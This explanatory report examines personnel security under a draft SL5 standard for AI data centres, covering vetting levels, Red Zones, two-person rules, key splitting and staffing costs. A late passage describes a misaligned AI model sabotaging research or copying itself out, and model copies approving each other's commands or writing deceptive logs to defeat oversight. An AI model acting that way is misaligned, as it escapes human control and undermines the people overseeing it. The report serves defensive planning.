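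The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It assumes the attacker is a state operation equal to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main user would be a developer that gains more from using its models internally than from selling access, because they can almost automate AI research. If that developer also offered the same model through ordinary clouds, technicians there could still reach those copies.

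The protected cluster has no connection to outside networks. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" contain the systems that work directly with the weights. All the cluster's equipment is in "Red Zones", rooms built to a subset of the US government's standard for handling intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier without gaps, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. A customer's mesh cage in a shared colocation hall would not qualify, so the building's owner would have to build a separate room.

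These rules also affect engineers who never touch a server. Any computer with a network path to the protected information must be in a Red Zone, so an engineer could not log in from home to fix a stalled machine. Microsoft's digital escorts could not have worked with engineers in ordinary offices abroad either. Computers in the Weight Enclaves run only tested and signed code, so an engineer could not paste in a newly written script.

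### Five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, an organisation gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It reviews the levels once a year and whenever a job changes significantly. Vetting and duties increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form and basic checks | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
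| SenL-3 | The form and deeper checks | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge the rules on dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The draft calls the form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. With a 13-month cycle, an employer would learn of an arrest about six and a half months later on average, compared with two and a half years with a five-year cycle.

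The employer monitors staff between screenings, with periodic criminal checks and account audits at the two lowest levels and intensive monitoring of custodians' activity on restricted systems at SenL-5. A single insider-threat programme coordinates computer security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Such coordination might have helped Opexus when it dismissed the Akhter brothers.

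The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets out a similar system for federal agencies, with three sensitivity levels for national security jobs based on how much damage the person could do to national security. The SL5 levels depend on access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues leave the full definitions and the triggers for action to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025.

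### A colocation technician under the SL5 rules

The SL5 standard has no legal force, so, like the existing screening standards, it would bind a colocation company only through a contract. The draft calls for the main contractor to pass security requirements on to its relevant subcontractors, and for checks on suppliers four or five steps away in the supply chain.

A colocation company's technician who replaces drives in a Red Zone may enter without an escort if he has passed SenL-5 vetting, but only with another authorised person. If he hasn't passed, a SenL-5 holder must stay beside him throughout, and somebody must log everything he does. The same escort and logging requirements apply to vendors' engineers and even to staff with SenL-4.

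The entry rule also requires two authorised people to be in the room at all times. On a literal reading, a technician under escort does not count as one of them, so replacing a drive would take three people. However, the draft mentions only one escort, so the intended rule may be less strict.

SenL-5 is the level for people who look after the weights, which a technician who changes fans has no need to do. Giving it to every technician would enlarge the group that the developer most wants to keep small. Escorting them all would have the custodians watching repairs full-time. A level that admits technicians to the room but gives them no rights over the weights or the keys might work better, but the entry rule has no such level.

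The draft is clearer than Anthropic's policy about people who work for other companies. A cloud company's executive without SenL-5 would need an escort like any other visitor. But the draft allows either a chief security officer or the site's security manager to certify the room. If the site's security manager works for the cloud company, the executive may be his boss. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this private certification as an open question.

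Another open question is how far to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. The entry rule would not cover an electrician who services a shared power supply from outside the zones.

### Why private vetting may need government help

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and doubt that this is enough. Employers can use only sources legally open to private companies, so they may find nothing wrong with an applicant sent by a foreign intelligence service who has a real degree, a good work history and no criminal record. Government investigators can check the same person against intelligence files. A deliberate lie on the real SF-86 is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a private form usually risks losing only the job.

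The draft suggests three ways for the government to help. It could give the developer classified contracts, under which some of the developer's staff could obtain official clearances. It could share information, such as a warning about an applicant. Or Congress could create new legal authority, perhaps allowing officials to vet people who work only on private AI clusters.

The standard's wording may be changing. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the latest update. A web copy of the Task Force's *Personnel Screening* rule, which may be a working draft, lets the developer choose between a formal government partnership and the SenL system. It describes the partnership as the stronger option and the vetting of the most sensitive staff as an active area of research. Nevo lists personnel security among the main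 needs of a national programme to reach SL5.

A government clearance would not solve every problem. Microsoft's escorts had clearances, but many apparently lacked the skill to judge what they were pasting. Many AI engineers are not US citizens, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what screening would be equivalent to a clearance for them or for staff in foreign offices.

They also question how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. In Illinois, a private company generally needs a person's written consent before it collects their fingerprint or face scan. A developer could ask its own staff for consent when hiring them, but would need the colocation company and its subcontractors to get consent from their staff.

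### Three uses of the two-person rule

The two-person rule can apply to entering a room, running a command or unlocking a key. Each use protects against something the others don't. A second approval for commands doesn't stop a technician from pulling out a drive, and a partner in the data hall may not know what an engineer is typing elsewhere.

The SL5 draft requires a mantrap at every entrance to a Red Zone. This small chamber has two interlocking doors, which make it hard to follow somebody through. Everyone must identify themselves in more than one way. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge would probably have failed at a door that also checked a fingerprint. Software can then count the authorised people inside and raise an alarm when only one remains. If one partner needs a break, the other has to leave too or wait for a replacement.

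The count doesn't show whether the partners are watching each other. Two technicians at opposite ends of a hall satisfy the rule, but either could fit an interposer without the other noticing. They have to work at the same rack, and each needs to know enough about the repair to recognise a wrong step.

For commands, the system holds an engineer's request until a second authorised person approves it. The approval should cover the exact text, and the software can ensure this by recording the text's hash. Otherwise the engineer could get approval for a harmless script and replace it before it runs. If the operation involves the weights, the SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian.

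If Opexus had required a second approval for deleting a database, Muneeb Akhter could not have deleted 96 databases by himself. But if the company had also left his twin brother's account open, the two could have approved each other's requests.

For keys, the draft mentions "split knowledge", in which no single person has enough information to unlock the data. A simple method starts with a secret key *K*. A security module chooses a random string of bits *R* of the same length and gives *R* to one person. The other receives *K* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Together they can recover the key:

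R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K

Either share alone is just a random string and reveals nothing about the key. But if one person loses a share, the key is gone. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this. It hides the key in a straight line:

y = K + a·x (mod a large prime number)

The slope *a* is random, and each of, say, five custodians receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore *K*, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. The data stays recoverable if three custodians lose their shares. But five custodians form ten pairs, and any dishonest pair could unlock the data.

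Only a security module that never releases the complete key should combine the shares. If an ordinary server combines them in its memory, an engineer who controls that server can copy the key and use it alone from then on. A running cluster needs its keys available, so splitting them protects backups and stored checkpoints more than a model in use.

Splitting the key is also useful for weights in transit. The SL5 draft limits the outgoing bandwidth of each Weight Enclave and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. This creates a new job, carrying the weights between buildings, and the courier should have neither share of the key.

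### If one person in a thousand is compromised

Nobody knows how many technicians would betray a customer. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person has a chance *p* of 1 in 1,000 of being compromised by a bribe, a threat or a foreign service, and that each case is independent of the others. The formula for repeated calls to a help desk then gives the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one compromised person. The chance that it includes at least two is

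1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 86 per cent | About 59 per cent |
| 50 | About 5 per cent | About 0.1 per cent |

If the organisation assigns two people at random, the chance that both are compromised is *p*², or one in a million. The rule seems to make an inside theft a thousand times less likely than letting one person work alone.

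This is only true if technicians don't choose their own partners. Two compromised technicians who know about each other would volunteer for the same shift, and the chance that the group of 2,000 contains such a pair is about 59 per cent. The organisation should therefore let software draw the pairs, preferably shortly before the shift, so that a briber can't predict who will work together. It should also stop staff from swapping shifts freely.

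Even with random pairing, the group needs to be small, because more people form more pairs and any pair could consist of two compromised people. If 2,000 people work in pairs on 250 days a year, they form 250,000 pairs, and both members of a pair would be compromised about once every four years on average. With 50 people, there would be 6,250 pairs a year, and this would happen about once every 160 years.

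NIST suggests rotating people through dual authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion, but rotation has a weakness in a small group. If a group of 50 contains two compromised people, daily random pairing will bring them together about once every 49 working days. A small group is safer mainly because it probably doesn't contain two such people, so the organisation still has to vet its members carefully.

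It is also too optimistic to assume that technicians are compromised independently. At Coinbase's outsourcing firm, one bribed agent allegedly recruited colleagues. If a compromised technician's partner has a 1 in 10 chance of being compromised too, the chance that both are compromised rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. A state that places several trained applicants at the same provider would also raise that chance. In Habryka's scenario, an executive gives both technicians the same order, and the second is likely to follow it if the first does.

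A developer can reduce this danger by pairing one of its own employees with one of the provider's, though the SL5 entry rule does not require the two to have different employers. No single manager could then give orders to both or dismiss whichever one refuses. An attacker with $1 billion could still recruit at both companies, and would approach the people most likely to accept rather than staff at random.

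### What NIST's draft leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson focus on the computing environment of an AI data centre, meaning how people and programs access it, manage it, run jobs and store data. They intend their analysis as groundwork for later security guidelines, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. They write that such data centres currently lack established standards of their own.

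The draft of NIST SP 800-239 warns that trusted employees, contractors or administrators could steal or sabotage models, or expose them by accident. But it excludes the site perimeter, the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the people involved in operations. A "correlative initiative" is to cover these, but the draft gives no name or date for it. The draft therefore recognises a contractor who replaces drives as a threat, but has no rules on how to vet him, who should escort him or whether he may work alone. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, according to Guo and Tomlinson's announcement, and the text may still change.

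Their advice on insiders is mostly technical. They recommend a "zero trust" approach, which keeps checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This would make a stolen login less useful, but an engineer with a real repair to do would still pass the checks.

Guo and Tomlinson also want a human to give final approval to critical actions. Their main example of what this is meant to prevent is the release of a model without proper approval. A provider could apply the same mechanism to firmware updates or checkpoint exports. If the person who proposes a change cannot also approve it, the mechanism becomes a two-person rule for commands.

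The draft standards also count AI agents as insiders, because agents act autonomously. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. A provider might let one read error logs, restart servers or move jobs between machines, which would give it some of a site reliability engineer's access. The provider can't run a criminal record check on an agent, but it can limit the agent's credentials, record its commands and require a person's approval for destructive actions.

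Thiergart and colleagues similarly treat a misaligned or compromised AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider. They leave defences specific to such a model to a later revision, though many of their defences against foreign states would also hinder it.

Agents could also weaken the two-person rule. If one copy of a model proposes a command and another copy approves it, a shared flaw or a deceptive log entry may cause both to make the same mistake, so the second copy's approval may add little protection. A human approver who reads the command is a more independent check, as long as the agents don't send so many requests that the approver stops reading them.

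### Repairs, night shifts and the supply of vetted people

Hardware fails daily or even hourly, so extra minutes per repair matter. Measured costs for SL5 staffing are scarce. MATS's *Guy*, an undated profile of one of the draft's authors, says the team is building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers. The team could time repairs there. Until such figures exist, assumed numbers give an idea of the scale.

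Suppose that one pair handles all repairs, and that faults and repair times vary randomly. With *f* faults an hour and a pair that can complete *m* repairs an hour, the average time from a fault to the finished repair is

1 / (m − f)

If one server fails each hour and a repair takes 40 minutes on average, the pair can complete 1.5 repairs an hour, and the average server is back after two hours. If inspections and paperwork add ten minutes to each repair, the average rises to five hours, because faults pile up while the pair is busy. A second pair would bring the average down to about one hour.

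Keeping one pair on duty at all times requires about ten people. There are 168 hours in a week, and after holidays, sickness and training a person may be available for about 34 of them, so each post needs five people. A team of 50 could therefore keep five pairs on duty at all times. If each vendor's visit needs two SenL-5 holders in addition to the visitor, one of those pairs would be unavailable for other work until the visitor left.

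The provider can employ fewer technicians if failed servers wait for the day shift. Keeping a pair on duty for eight hours a day takes about four people, instead of ten for a pair around the clock. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that keeps a training run going after a failure by having the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of the step. A spare server then takes over until someone repairs the broken one. If each server has eight accelerators that rent for $3 an hour, keeping one spare costs about $210,000 a year. In a cluster with one failure a day, a few spares would cost less than a night shift.

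At one failure an hour, about 24 servers would break between daily visits, and enough spares to replace them would cost about $5 million a year. A night shift would then be cheaper, if the company can find people who pass the vetting. Some faults can't wait for the next visit, such as a broken network switch or cooling pump that affects many servers.

Finding those people may be harder than paying them. They need a technician's skills, must pass the interviews and must accept monitoring and limits on their private lives, when other data centres offer the same work without these conditions. Suppose a team of 50 loses ten people a year and vetting a replacement takes six months. If the company starts looking only when somebody leaves, five posts will be empty on average. It can instead recruit earlier and keep vetted people in reserve. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access during vetting,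 with compensating controls, but escorting a new technician takes time from a team that is already short of staff.

A developer that starts vetting staff only once it wants SL5 could lose most of the Task Force's six-month target to interviews. To meet the target, it would have to build up the team in advance, at a colocation company whose other customers gain little from it.

Responding to suspicious events also reduces the computing time available. If a sensor detects that someone has opened a server without a repair ticket, the safest response is to take the machine out of service and inspect it. The value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A night manager with a stalled training run and one custodian off sick will be tempted to skip the inspection or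 let somebody work alone. The company can make that less likely by deciding beforehand who may grant exceptions and choosing someone whose bonus doesn't depend on keeping the cluster running.

Emergencies need separate rules. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A technician who smells smoke should be able to cut the power without waiting for a partner, and firefighters will have to enter without SenL-5. One person can safely be allowed to shut machines down if it still takes two to restart them and release the keys to the weights. Before the restart, staff would have to inspect every server that anyone could have reached while the doors were open.
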